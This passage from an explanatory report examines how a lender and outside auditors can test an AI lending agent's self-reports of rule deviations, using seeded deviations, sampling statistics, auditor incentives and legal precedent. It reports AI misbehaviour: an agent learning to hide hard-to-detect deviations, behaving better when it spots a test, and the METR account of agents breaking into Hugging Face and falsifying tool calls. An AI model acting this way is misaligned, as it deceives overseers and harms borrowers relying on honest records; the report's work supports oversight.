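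The same inequality shows the problem with the lender using a single penalty for all admissions. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for a hidden deviation that the lender discovers and 50 points for one that it admits. The log exposes 95% of hidden deviations from Rule 1, so the agent loses an average of 95 points by hiding one and does better to admit it. For Rule 3, where the lender might discover 2%, the agent loses an average of 2 points by hiding a deviation and 50 by admitting it. The agent would learn to admit deviations involving documents but hide those involving health information.

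### What human reporting schemes offer

Two American schemes greatly reduce penalties for those who report their own violations. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, but NASA receives the reports. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, companies disclose violations of environmental law directly to the agency that enforces it.

| | ASRS | EPA Audit Policy |
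|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Individuals, such as pilots | Companies and other regulated bodies |
| **Deadline** | 10 days | 21 days after discovery |
| **Benefit** | No civil penalty or suspension of a certificate | The penalty for the seriousness of the violation falls by 100%, or by 75% without a systematic search |
| **Main exclusions** | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, FAA violations in the previous five years | Serious actual harm, recent repeat violations, violations found through legally required monitoring |

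The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the sanction because it regards the report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It has also committed not to use the reports for disciplinary action, according to NASA (2021). To keep ASRS analysts independent, NASA bars them from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. Slides by NASA (2017) describe ASRS as a system for learning, not for accountability or enforcement.

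That is hard to copy in full, because the lender needs its trail for both purposes. NASA removes names and destroys the original reports after processing, while the lender must keep the originals so that an auditor can check them. The lender can still have one group read the reports to improve the agent and another decide whether a colleague made a mistake. Neither group should work for the team that built the agent.

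EPA's 21-day disclosure period starts when anyone in the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. The company must then correct the violation, usually within 60 days of discovery. The lender could adopt the same test internally, so that the time for escalation starts at a plausible admission rather than at the end of the review. A limit can also be too short. The policy originally allowed 10 days, and 53 of the first 274 disclosures came late, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. About half of those 53 met every other condition. The revised policy (EPA, 2000) extended the period to 21 days.

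The exclusion for legally required monitoring would matter to a lender if a country wrote a similar policy for AI. If self-reports counted as legally required logs, the deviations they reveal might earn no discount. Australia may be the first test. After the Medicare incident, its government accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no start date.

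Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggest that this was justified. However, an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records, and none among those with poor records. It would therefore be risky to treat a disclosure as good news about an organisation without also looking at its record.

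Checking less in response to self-reports would be riskier still with a model. A company that discloses a violation pays lawyers, attracts attention and may pay a fine. One that doesn't mean to improve therefore has reason to stay silent, so a disclosure can be evidence of the company's intentions. The lender's agent writes its report because the software is set up to require one, and it loses nothing by admitting a deviation. If the agent admits to 800 deviations, the lender has learned about those 800 requests, but it has no grounds for checking the agent less.

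Promises of leniency don't carry over to AI systems either. A pilot who hears about the waiver may decide to file a report next week, but the lender's agent doesn't learn from how the lender treated its last report unless someone retrains it or puts that history into its prompt. Ordinary training also does little to make an agent prefer the certainty that Kaplow and Shavell's offenders value, because it raises the average score and gives no extra reward for avoiding risk.

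Human schemes also benefit from many witnesses. Two pilots and a controller may each report the same near miss, and one may mention what the others overlooked. The lender's 100,000 self-reports all come from the same model, which can misread a word the same way every time. It misread "amount" in 19 requests and reported none of them.

The incentives in these schemes apply more directly to the lender's employees, who have bonuses and careers to protect. A product manager whose bonus depends on a low count of reported deviations has good reason to prefer a model that reports fewer. The lender could leave the count out of its performance targets and reward teams for finding the cause of a deviation, including one the agent didn't report.

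## How can an external auditor test the self-reports?

A product manager whose bonus depends on a low count may also help choose the model, the wording of the question and the entries that reviewers open. An investor or supervisor who wants to know how often the agent breaks the rules therefore needs figures from outside the lender. An external auditor can produce them in seven steps:

1. Agree with the lender on the policy, its versions and the period.
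2. Get the number of decisions from a source outside the audit trail.
3. Run *seeded deviations* for each rule. These are test cases in which the auditor knows that the agent broke a rule and can see whether it reports this.
4. Check a random sample of the reported deviations.
5. Check a separate random sample of clean entries against source documents.
6. Estimate the total number of deviations.
7. Repeat the tests after any change of model or prompt.

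The figures below are for the lender's second year. The auditor sees 2,780 reported deviations and 97,220 clean entries, but doesn't know that the agent actually deviated 1,000 times and didn't report 200 of them.

### Fixing the policy and the population

The lender reworded Rule 2 in May 2027, so the auditor needs to know which wording applied on each day. The auditor also needs a decision on anything the policy leaves open, such as whether two consecutive payslips count as two documents. If the auditor and the lender settle such questions only after a case is disputed, the lender has a reason to favour whichever reading clears the agent.

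The software gate the lender added in May should make later deviations from Rule 2 rare, so a full-year average would describe neither period well. The auditor should report results for that rule separately for the periods before and after the gate was added.

The number of decisions comes from the payment and mail systems, as in the calculation of capture coverage. The auditor should draw the samples from the list of decisions in those systems, not from the trail, so that the samples can include decisions without a self-report. The auditor must count those reports as missing and not substitute decisions that have one. In this example, every decision has a self-report.

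The lender should send a hash of the whole trail to an outside party before the auditor picks any cases, and the auditor should generate the random selection. Otherwise someone at the lender could correct just the entries the auditor is about to open.

### Running seeded deviations

The auditor can set up cases in which the agent is likely to break a rule without being told to. An agent that skips a document on instruction may not regard this as a deviation. The auditor runs many of these cases on a test copy with the same model, prompt and tools, and keeps the ones in which the records prove a deviation.

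To test Rule 1, the auditor could give the agent a bank statement that is 60 pages long or slow to load, then check the document store's access list to see whether the agent opened it. To test Rule 2, the auditor could switch off the new gate and submit a borrower's request to postpone several instalments that together exceed €10,000, though none does alone.

An auditor can't tell from the logs whether a hospital note influenced a refusal, so testing Rule 3 requires pairs of files that are identical except for the note. Suppose the agent refuses 30 of 100 requests with the note and 10 of 100 without it. The note then accounts for about 20 refusals, give or take about ten due to chance, though nobody can tell which ones. If the agent reports using health information in only five cases, it is probably reporting about a quarter of its deviations. The same method works for Rule 4. If changing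 one fact in the file turns most refusals into approvals, that fact was decisive and the refusal letter should have named it.

The auditor also needs test cases in which the agent complied, to measure false reports.

If the agent reports 80 of 100 seeded deviations, its recall on those cases is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%. Recall in live use may well be lower, partly because the agent may not detect some deviations. It can report that it skipped a slow document, but misreading "amount" gives it no sign of an error. The agent might also recognise a test from a made-up name or a suspiciously neat payslip and behave better than usual. The auditor can reduce that risk by copying the format and untidiness of real requests.

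### Estimating the total

The auditor now turns to real decisions and draws 400 of the 2,780 reported deviations. Reviewers confirm 115 of them:

115 / 400 × 2,780 ≈ 799

For each of 1,000 clean entries, reviewers compare the form, the borrower's documents, the event log and the letter with what the agent reported. They find two deviations:

2 / 1,000 × 97,220 ≈ 194

| | Entries | Checked | Deviations found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
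|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported deviations** | 2,780 | 400 | 115 | 799 | about 680 to 920 |
| **Clean entries** | 97,220 | 1,000 | 2 | 194 | about 24 to 700 |

Together the estimates come to 993 deviations, close to the true 1,000, but this is partly luck. Each deviation that reviewers find among the clean entries adds 97 to the estimate, so the auditor would have estimated 292 missed deviations if reviewers had found one more, or 97 if they had found one fewer.

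The exact 95% interval for the deviation rate runs from 0.024% to 0.72%. At the lower rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or more deviations only 2.5% of the time. At the upper rate, it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates by 97,220 gives 24 and 700 deviations.

The agent's estimated recall is 799 / 993, or 80%. But if the agent missed 700 deviations, its recall was only 53%, and if it missed 24, it was 97%. The estimate rests on two cases, which are too few to justify publishing the 80% without this range.

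The seeded deviations provide a cross-check. If the agent reports 80% of its deviations and about 799 reports are real, the total should be 799 / 0.8, or about 999. If the agent had reported 95% of the seeded deviations, the auditor would have to consider whether the test cases were too easy.

Checking more entries narrows the interval but takes longer. If the auditor checked 10,000 clean entries and found 20 deviations, the interval would run from about 119 to 300. At 20 minutes an entry, that would take more than 3,300 hours. For Rules 1 and 2, a program can check every request with much less work. The auditor should use its own program, or at least one it has tested, because a fault in the lender's version would affect both sets of figures.

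Reviewers will not be able to settle every case. Suppose that, besides the two deviations, they find 30 clean entries where a borrower's file contains a hospital note and nothing shows whether the agent used it. The sample then contains anywhere from 2 to 32 deviations, and the estimated number of deviations among all clean entries could be as high as 3,111. The auditor should report the unsettled cases separately, because counting them as compliant would reward the lender for keeping poor records.

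### When the sample contains no deviation

Reviewers may check hundreds of clean entries and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all clean entries hides a deviation, the chance that n random entries contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the sample size needed to exclude a rate of p with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, n is 299 after rounding up. For 0.2%, it is 1,497. A quick approximation is 3 / p.

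A 1% rate would mean 972 missed deviations among the lender's clean entries, nearly as many as all the deviations the agent made that year, so excluding a rate that high gives little reassurance. At the lender's true rate, a sample of 299 clean entries would contain no deviation 54% of the time. The auditor should therefore choose the rate to exclude before sampling, according to how many missed deviations would matter. The formula applies only if reviewers find no deviations. If they find any, the auditor has to calculate an interval instead.

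### Rare and serious deviations

Suppose a hospital note led to an unlawful refusal in ten of the 97,220 clean entries. These may be the most harmful decisions of the year, but a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

The auditor can do much better by sampling only the entries that could contain such cases. Perhaps only 500 clean entries concern refused borrowers with health information in their files. If the auditor checks 250 of those, the chance of including at least one of the ten cases is 99.9%. Reviewers can then rerun each request without the note to see whether the decision changes. The auditor has to find the 500 files through the document store, because the agent may have wrongly reported that a file contains no health information.

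Results from such a targeted sample apply only to the group it came from. If reviewers find five deviations in the 250 sampled entries, the estimate for the group of 500 is ten. Applying the same 2% rate to all clean entries would give an unsupported estimate of 1,944. The auditor should estimate each group separately and then add the estimates.

Other groups worth targeting are refusals just before a missed payment, requests close to €10,000, and sessions that crashed or ran unusually long. Complaints are useful too, though borrowers rarely complain about mistakes they can't see.

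### When another AI model does the checking

Because people take so long, an auditor will be tempted to have an AI model read all 97,220 clean entries. AI judges can be too lenient, as the comparison with a human coder showed. A model can also overlook the same deviations as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this:

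Pr(both miss) = p_A × p_B + ρ × √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

p_A is the chance that the agent misses a deviation, p_B is the chance that the checker misses it, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same cases.

Suppose the checker, like the agent, misses 20% of the lender's 1,000 deviations.

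| Correlation ρ | Deviations both miss | Found by the checker among the 200 that the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 40 | 160 |
| **0.5** | 120 | 80 |
| **0.9** | 184 | 16 |
| **1** | 200 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the agent and the checker together find 816 deviations, and the auditor might well conclude that the agent had reported nearly every deviation.

A standard correction for missed cases doesn't help. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. An auditor could similarly multiply the 800 deviations the agent reported by the 800 the checker found, and divide by the number on both lists. If the misses were independent, 640 would be on both lists and the estimate would be 1,000, which is correct. At a correlation of 0.9, 784 are on both lists and the estimate is 816, the same as the number of distinct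 deviations already found. The method assumes a large overlap means few cases remain, but here the overlap comes from a shared blind spot.

Adding checkers helps little if they all fail on the same cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a formula from survey sampling in which n checkers are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. Using checkers from different companies may not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

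In an older experiment on ordinary software, 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some cases are evidently hard for everyone, so a human reviewer may misread the same ambiguous payslip as the agent, even though the two don't share a model.

The auditor can measure the problem by giving the checker the seeded deviations that the agent failed to report. If the checker catches only 8% of them, as in the table's row for 0.9, the sample needed to exclude a rate of 0.2% rises from 1,497 to about 18,700. It is then cheaper to have people check fewer entries and to use the AI checker only to suggest where to look.

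### After a change of model or prompt

An auditor's figures for the lender's first year would have been wrong for the second, because the new prompt changed the rates of deviations and false reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, calls this problem configuration drift. A new system prompt, filter, tool or document source can change how the system behaves even if the model stays the same.

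An audit opinion should name the model release, the prompt template, the version of the self-report question and the document reader it covers. If any of these changes, the opinion no longer applies to new decisions. The proposal has a similar rule for its stricter audits, whose certificates lapse automatically after a material change.

The auditor can repeat the tests without waiting another year. It can run 100 seeded deviations per rule before the new version goes live. After launch, the lender produces about 266 clean entries a day, so it has 1,497 within six days. Running a few seeded deviations every week might also reveal changes that the model's provider hasn't announced. The auditor should replace the test cases regularly and keep them from the team that writes the prompts, which might otherwise tune the agent to pass them.

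### What access does the auditor need?

The tests require several kinds of access:

- the original self-reports with their corrections, the event logs and the outside copies of the hashes
- every version of the policy, the prompt and the self-report question, with dates and approvals
- borrowers' documents for the sampled cases, and the document store's access list
- read access to the payment and mail systems, and the model provider's stored copies of the calls
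- a test copy of the agent that the auditor can run without the lender choosing the cases
- private interviews with the people who write the prompts, review the reports and approve changes to the question

Outsiders can rarely tell in advance whether such checks are possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public papers and documents on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only four clearly showed an independent validator. Some of the systems may have controls that the public documents don't describe.

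METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the difference access makes. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

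OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' sessions, and later about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also had a separate dump of the messages the agents had exchanged. They drew 100 of these messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

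OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more transparent search, some of them already in the earlier set. Using the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent. METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with about 5% of all messages being untraced. The sample does show that the second set was far more complete than the first.

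With the larger set, the investigators could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They could also reconstruct the approximate order of events and read the agents' reasoning text. An auditor who had accepted the first selection would have based the findings on less than a third of the activity, and nothing in the transcripts would have shown that the rest was missing.

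The investigation had other limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, and the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation was outside the agreed questions.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where noted, no removal affected anything important to its conclusions.
- **Systems.** The investigators could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they couldn't run the main model involved.
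- **Integrity.** Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but more successful falsification might have left no trace.
- **Analysis.** There was too much text for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

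The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no case in which they had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. This is an example of the shared blind spot problem in a real investigation. However, METR also says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

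The lender's auditor can avoid some of these limits by contract. The contract should let the auditor, not the lender, define the search that selects the records. It should let the lender remove borrowers' data and trade secrets from the published report, but not findings. Falsified records are harder to deal with. To catch them, the auditor needs a second record that the agent could not alter.

### Who pays the auditor?

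METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commercial auditor whom the lender chooses and pays has a more obvious conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect of such a conflict in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The system had formal safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat that auditors could lose their licences.

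Auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers took measurements at the same places, and 59% of their readings were above the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow range just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Low audit fees partly explain this. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

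The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants to a different system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

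False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, which is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. In response, the plants reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since a higher fee without rechecks, for example, would leave room for side payments. The new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. Rechecking a refusal letter is also harder than repeating a pollution reading, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether the letter gave the true main reason.

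For the lender, the equivalent would be a fund, run by its supervisor or an industry association, that assigns an auditor at a fixed fee. A second auditor would recheck 20% of the 1,400 sampled cases, or 280. No current law requires the lender to join such a scheme, so it would probably have to start with a weaker version. The lender could fix the fee and contract length in advance, have its board rather than the agent's team choose the auditor, and pay separately for the rechecks.

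The supervisor could also test the auditor by planting deviations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. If the supervisor planted 20 known deviations among the 1,400 cases and the auditor found only 12, the supervisor would need to raise the estimate of total deviations.

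### Levels of assurance

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems as integrated wholes, found that over half the documents didn't specify who the auditor was, and that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Two other works from 2026 try to specify how far a reader can rely on an audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels. Its cost estimates are very uncertain and apply to large AI developers.

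| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What an audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| **2. Moderate** | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| **3. High** | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
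| **4. Very high** | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company says. At level 2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have examined directly, and they confirm that the system they tested is the one in use. The lender's audit would be closest to level 2, though much cheaper because it covers only one agent and four rules. Checking the 1,400 sampled cases would take about 467 hours.

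The proposal doesn't require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit until level 3. The experience in Gujarat casts some doubt on that threshold. The false readings there came from cheap, routine audits, and a lender's yearly audit is more likely to resemble those than a multi-year engagement with a full view of the company is.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many AI components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. They calculated that a conventional internal audit, with an AI checker from the same model family and the provider's logs as evidence, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions, including that 90% of such a checker's misses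 share a cause with the agent's, and nobody has measured it in a real audit.

The grades are useful even without the 5.9%. Suppose the lender pays an outside firm, which gets a 2 for control, and people do the checking, which gets a 3 for shared components. If the checkers rely only on the agent's self-reports, the evidence gets a 0, and so does the audit. If they use event logs whose hashes an outsider has held since the night of each decision, both get a 2. To reach 3, the lender would need an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and logging on protected hardware that prevents false records from being written.

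## What does a self-report prove about compliance?

An independent auditor can estimate how accurate the lender's self-reports are as a group, but a borrower who disputes a refusal, or a supervisor who looks into it, needs to know what a single entry proves. Even from the same model, with the same average accuracy, an entry that admits a deviation is very different evidence from one that reports none.

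### How much one entry changes the odds

In the second year the agent deviated on 1% of requests, so this is the chance of a deviation before anyone reads the self-report. The *likelihood ratio* of an entry shows how far the entry should change that chance. It compares how often such an entry appears when the agent deviated with how often it appears when the agent complied. The agent admits 80% of its deviations and falsely reports a deviation on 2% of compliant requests:

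LR of an admission = 0.80 / 0.02 = 40

LR of a clean entry = 0.20 / 0.98 ≈ 0.204

Multiplying the odds of a deviation by this ratio gives the new odds. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99:

after an admission: 40 to 99, or 40 / 139 ≈ 28.8%

after a clean entry: 0.204 to 99, or 0.204 / 99.204 ≈ 0.21%

Counting entries gives the same results, since 800 of the 2,780 admissions are real and 200 of the 97,220 clean entries are wrong.

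An admission is strong evidence of a deviation, but at the lender it is still more likely to be false than true because deviations are so rare. A clean entry raises the probability that a request was compliant by less than one percentage point, because the agent's general record already put that probability at 99%.

The ratios carry over to other departments better than the percentages do. If the agent deviated on 10% of requests in another department, the same ratios would put the probability of a deviation at 82% after an admission and 2.2% after a clean entry. This assumes that recall and the false-report rate stay the same, which the lender would have to test.

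Admissions are also easier to confirm than clean entries. The document store's access list can confirm an admission such as "Did not open the bank statement". No single fact can confirm a clean entry, because it covers four rules and everything the agent did. An average month has about 8,100 clean entries, and about 17 of them omit a deviation.

A second clean entry from a fresh session would reduce the estimated chance of a deviation from 0.21% to 0.04%, but only if the two sessions' errors were independent.

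### Deviations the agent never reports

These figures are averages over different kinds of deviation. Suppose 50 of the 200 missed deviations are of a kind the agent never reports, because something in the file affected its decision without the agent detecting it. The agent then wrongly reports that it followed Rule 3, or that its refusal letter gave the true main reason.

| | Deviations | Reported | Chance before reading | Chance after a clean entry |
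|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinds the agent sometimes reports** | 950 | 800 | 0.95% | 0.15% |
| **Kind it never reports** | 50 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 800 | 1% | 0.21% |

For the 50, the likelihood ratio of a clean entry is 1 / 0.98, or 1.02, so a clean entry gives the reader almost no information about them. It makes them very slightly more likely, because it rules out the admissions, which include none of them.

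Better training might not help. If a new model reported all 950 of the other deviations, its recall would be 95%, and the lender could reasonably call it very accurate. But a clean entry would still provide no evidence about the remaining 50, which would be the only deviations left among the clean entries.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose all 50 cases occurred among 10,000 refusals. A refused borrower would then have a 0.5% chance of being one of the 50, ten times the average, and an entry that reports no deviation would not lower that chance.

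Nobody can calculate the figure of 50 from the self-reports. An auditor can estimate part of it by testing the system on pairs of files that differ only in a hospital note, but such tests detect only the influences that someone thought to vary.

### How auditors treat management's own statements

Financial auditors also have to decide how much to rely on statements from an interested party. Under the international auditing standard ISA 580, they must obtain *written representations*, a letter in which managers confirm, for example, that they have disclosed all relevant records. According to the edition published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA (2022), these statements are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Under an older edition from the UK regulator, the FRC, even reliable representations don't change how much other evidence the auditor needs.

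The PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, sets similar rules for the letter in AS 2805 of its *Auditing Standards*. The letter complements the auditor's own procedures but can't replace them. Even if the auditor has already checked a company's dealings with related parties and found them in order, management must confirm them in writing.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. The lender's 97,220 clean entries all come from the same model, so a supervisor who doubts one of them shouldn't find the full set more convincing.

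AS 2805 also covers cases where little other evidence exists. If a company plans to close a line of business, the auditor may have no good way to corroborate the plan, and the letter then provides evidence of what management intends. Self-reports under Rule 3 have a similar use. But under the standard, the letter can't replace a necessary check on a material matter. If something prevents the auditor from carrying out that check, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. By the same logic, an auditor who can't test Rule 3 should exclude it from the opinion instead of relying on the clean entries.

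The comparison is limited because managers who sign the letter take responsibility as well as supply information. In the PCAOB's sample letter, managers confirm that they are responsible for the accounts, and the PCAOB's standard calls for current managers to sign even for periods before they arrived. They may know little about those periods, but they can answer for the company. An auditor can question them again a month later, and they may face dismissal or a lawsuit if they lied. The agent can't be held accountable, and its session will no longer exist when the auditor has more questions.

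For these reasons, a self-report deserves less weight than a finance director's signed letter. But auditors can use seeded deviations to measure the likelihood ratio of an agent's self-report. The likelihood ratio of a finance director's letter is unknown, because nobody stages frauds to see how many a director admits.

A false statement in management's letter is also more serious than a wrong clean entry. Under the Australian version of ISA 580, published by the AUASB, an auditor who can't resolve a conflict between the letter and other evidence must reconsider management's competence and integrity, and what that implies for the rest of the evidence. The lender expects 200 wrong clean entries a year, so one doesn't raise the same doubts, but the auditor should still look for others like it.

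The lender can still have a person vouch for the parts of the process that people control. Its head of risk could confirm in writing that the software sent the agreed question after every decision, that nobody removed entries, and that the auditor received every version of the policy. These claims also need checking, but someone would be accountable for them.

### Compliance depends on what the rule means

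The calculations so far assume that each decision either broke a rule or didn't. But suppose a borrower's payslip shows €900 in wages and €600 in sick pay. The agent counts €1,500 as income, grants the request and reports that it followed Rule 3, "Do not use health information".

On a strict reading, this is a deviation, because the sick-pay line reveals that the borrower has been ill and the agent used that line to reach its decision. A narrower reading is that the rule only forbids holding an illness against a borrower, and the agent merely added up the income. Rule 1 gives some support to the narrower reading, since it tells the agent to check income against the documents, and the agent can hardly do that while ignoring 40% of the payslip. But a lender that wants to keep all health data out of its decisions could reasonably insist on the strict reading.

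In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a criterion for yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A record can be used to answer such a question only if some procedure could work out the correct answer from the record's content. Janssen argues that the record must therefore contain a *typing*, which places the event in the category that the rule uses, for instance by marking a file as protected data. It must also contain the *relation* on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of information was derived from another.

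The log can show that the agent read the sick pay line and that its income total includes the €600. It can't show whether the agent used health information, because nobody has decided whether sick pay counts as health information. When a refusal follows a hospital note, everyone agrees that the note is health information, but the log can't show whether the refusal resulted from it, because that depends on processing inside the model. Janssen explicitly excludes a model's internal state from what such records can capture.

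A self-report reading "Rule 3 complied" supplies both missing pieces, but they are the agent's own classification of the events and its own account of how they relate to the rule, and either may be wrong. Janssen makes the same point about records in general. A record that meets the criterion is readable for a given question, but someone may have classified the events falsely.

The dispute over sick pay can matter more than the agent's accuracy. For example, the agent might have counted sick pay as income in 600 otherwise compliant requests and reported no deviation in any of them.

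| | Narrow reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviations** | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| **Missed deviations** | 200 | 800 |
| **Recall** | 80% | 50% |
| **Chance of a deviation after a clean entry** | 0.21% | 0.82% |

Not one record differs between the two columns.

Records can be informative when they are designed for the right question. Another of Janssen's examples is whether a human could have intervened, which requires both authority and enough time. For the €2,400 payslip request, the software recorded the decision at 10:14:07 and the letter at 10:14:09. If the clock was right, nobody had time to intervene, whatever their formal authority. Janssen therefore argues that a log may satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and still fail to show that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

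The criterion rests on reasoning from four worked examples. Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion, but nobody has run it yet. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one from a plain log, one from a log with relations added, and one from a record with both relations and typing. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The criterion also leaves out fairness and non-discrimination, which are patterns across many decisions. Even a perfect record of the sick-pay request wouldn't show whether the lender treats ill borrowers fairly.

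### The Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can follow when an organisation, and then the courts, treat a computer record as the truth. From 1999 the Post Office required subpostmasters, who run its branches, to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

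In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and legislation quashed hundreds more in 2024. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported delays in reviewing cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud with the Post Office's support.

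A legal presumption made the subpostmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Parliament had previously required prosecutors to show that the computer worked properly, but repealed that requirement in 1999. Subpostmasters who disputed a shortfall therefore needed evidence of faults in Horizon, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The call did not itself change the law, but Parliament may have done so since.

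A borrower could end up in a similar position. Suppose she claims that the lender refused her because of a hospital stay, and the lender produces an entry reading "Rule 3 complied" and a hash that an outsider has held since that night. The hash shows that nobody changed the entry later, but the entry could still have been false when it was written. She has no access to the model, the prompt or the other files, so if a court presumed that the entry was correct, she would have almost no way to challenge it.

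The presumption also fits self-reports badly, even if one accepts it for other software. A ledger that shows a nonexistent shortfall has malfunctioned. But a language model that falsely reports no deviations may be working as its provider intended, because the provider built it to generate plausible text and never guaranteed that each statement would be true. Showing that the computer worked correctly would therefore not answer the borrower's question.

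The lender should not rely on the statistics either. It could tell the court that 99.8% of clean entries are correct, but it could have claimed nearly the same rate of compliance without any entry, and the figure describes the other borrowers much better than it describes her.

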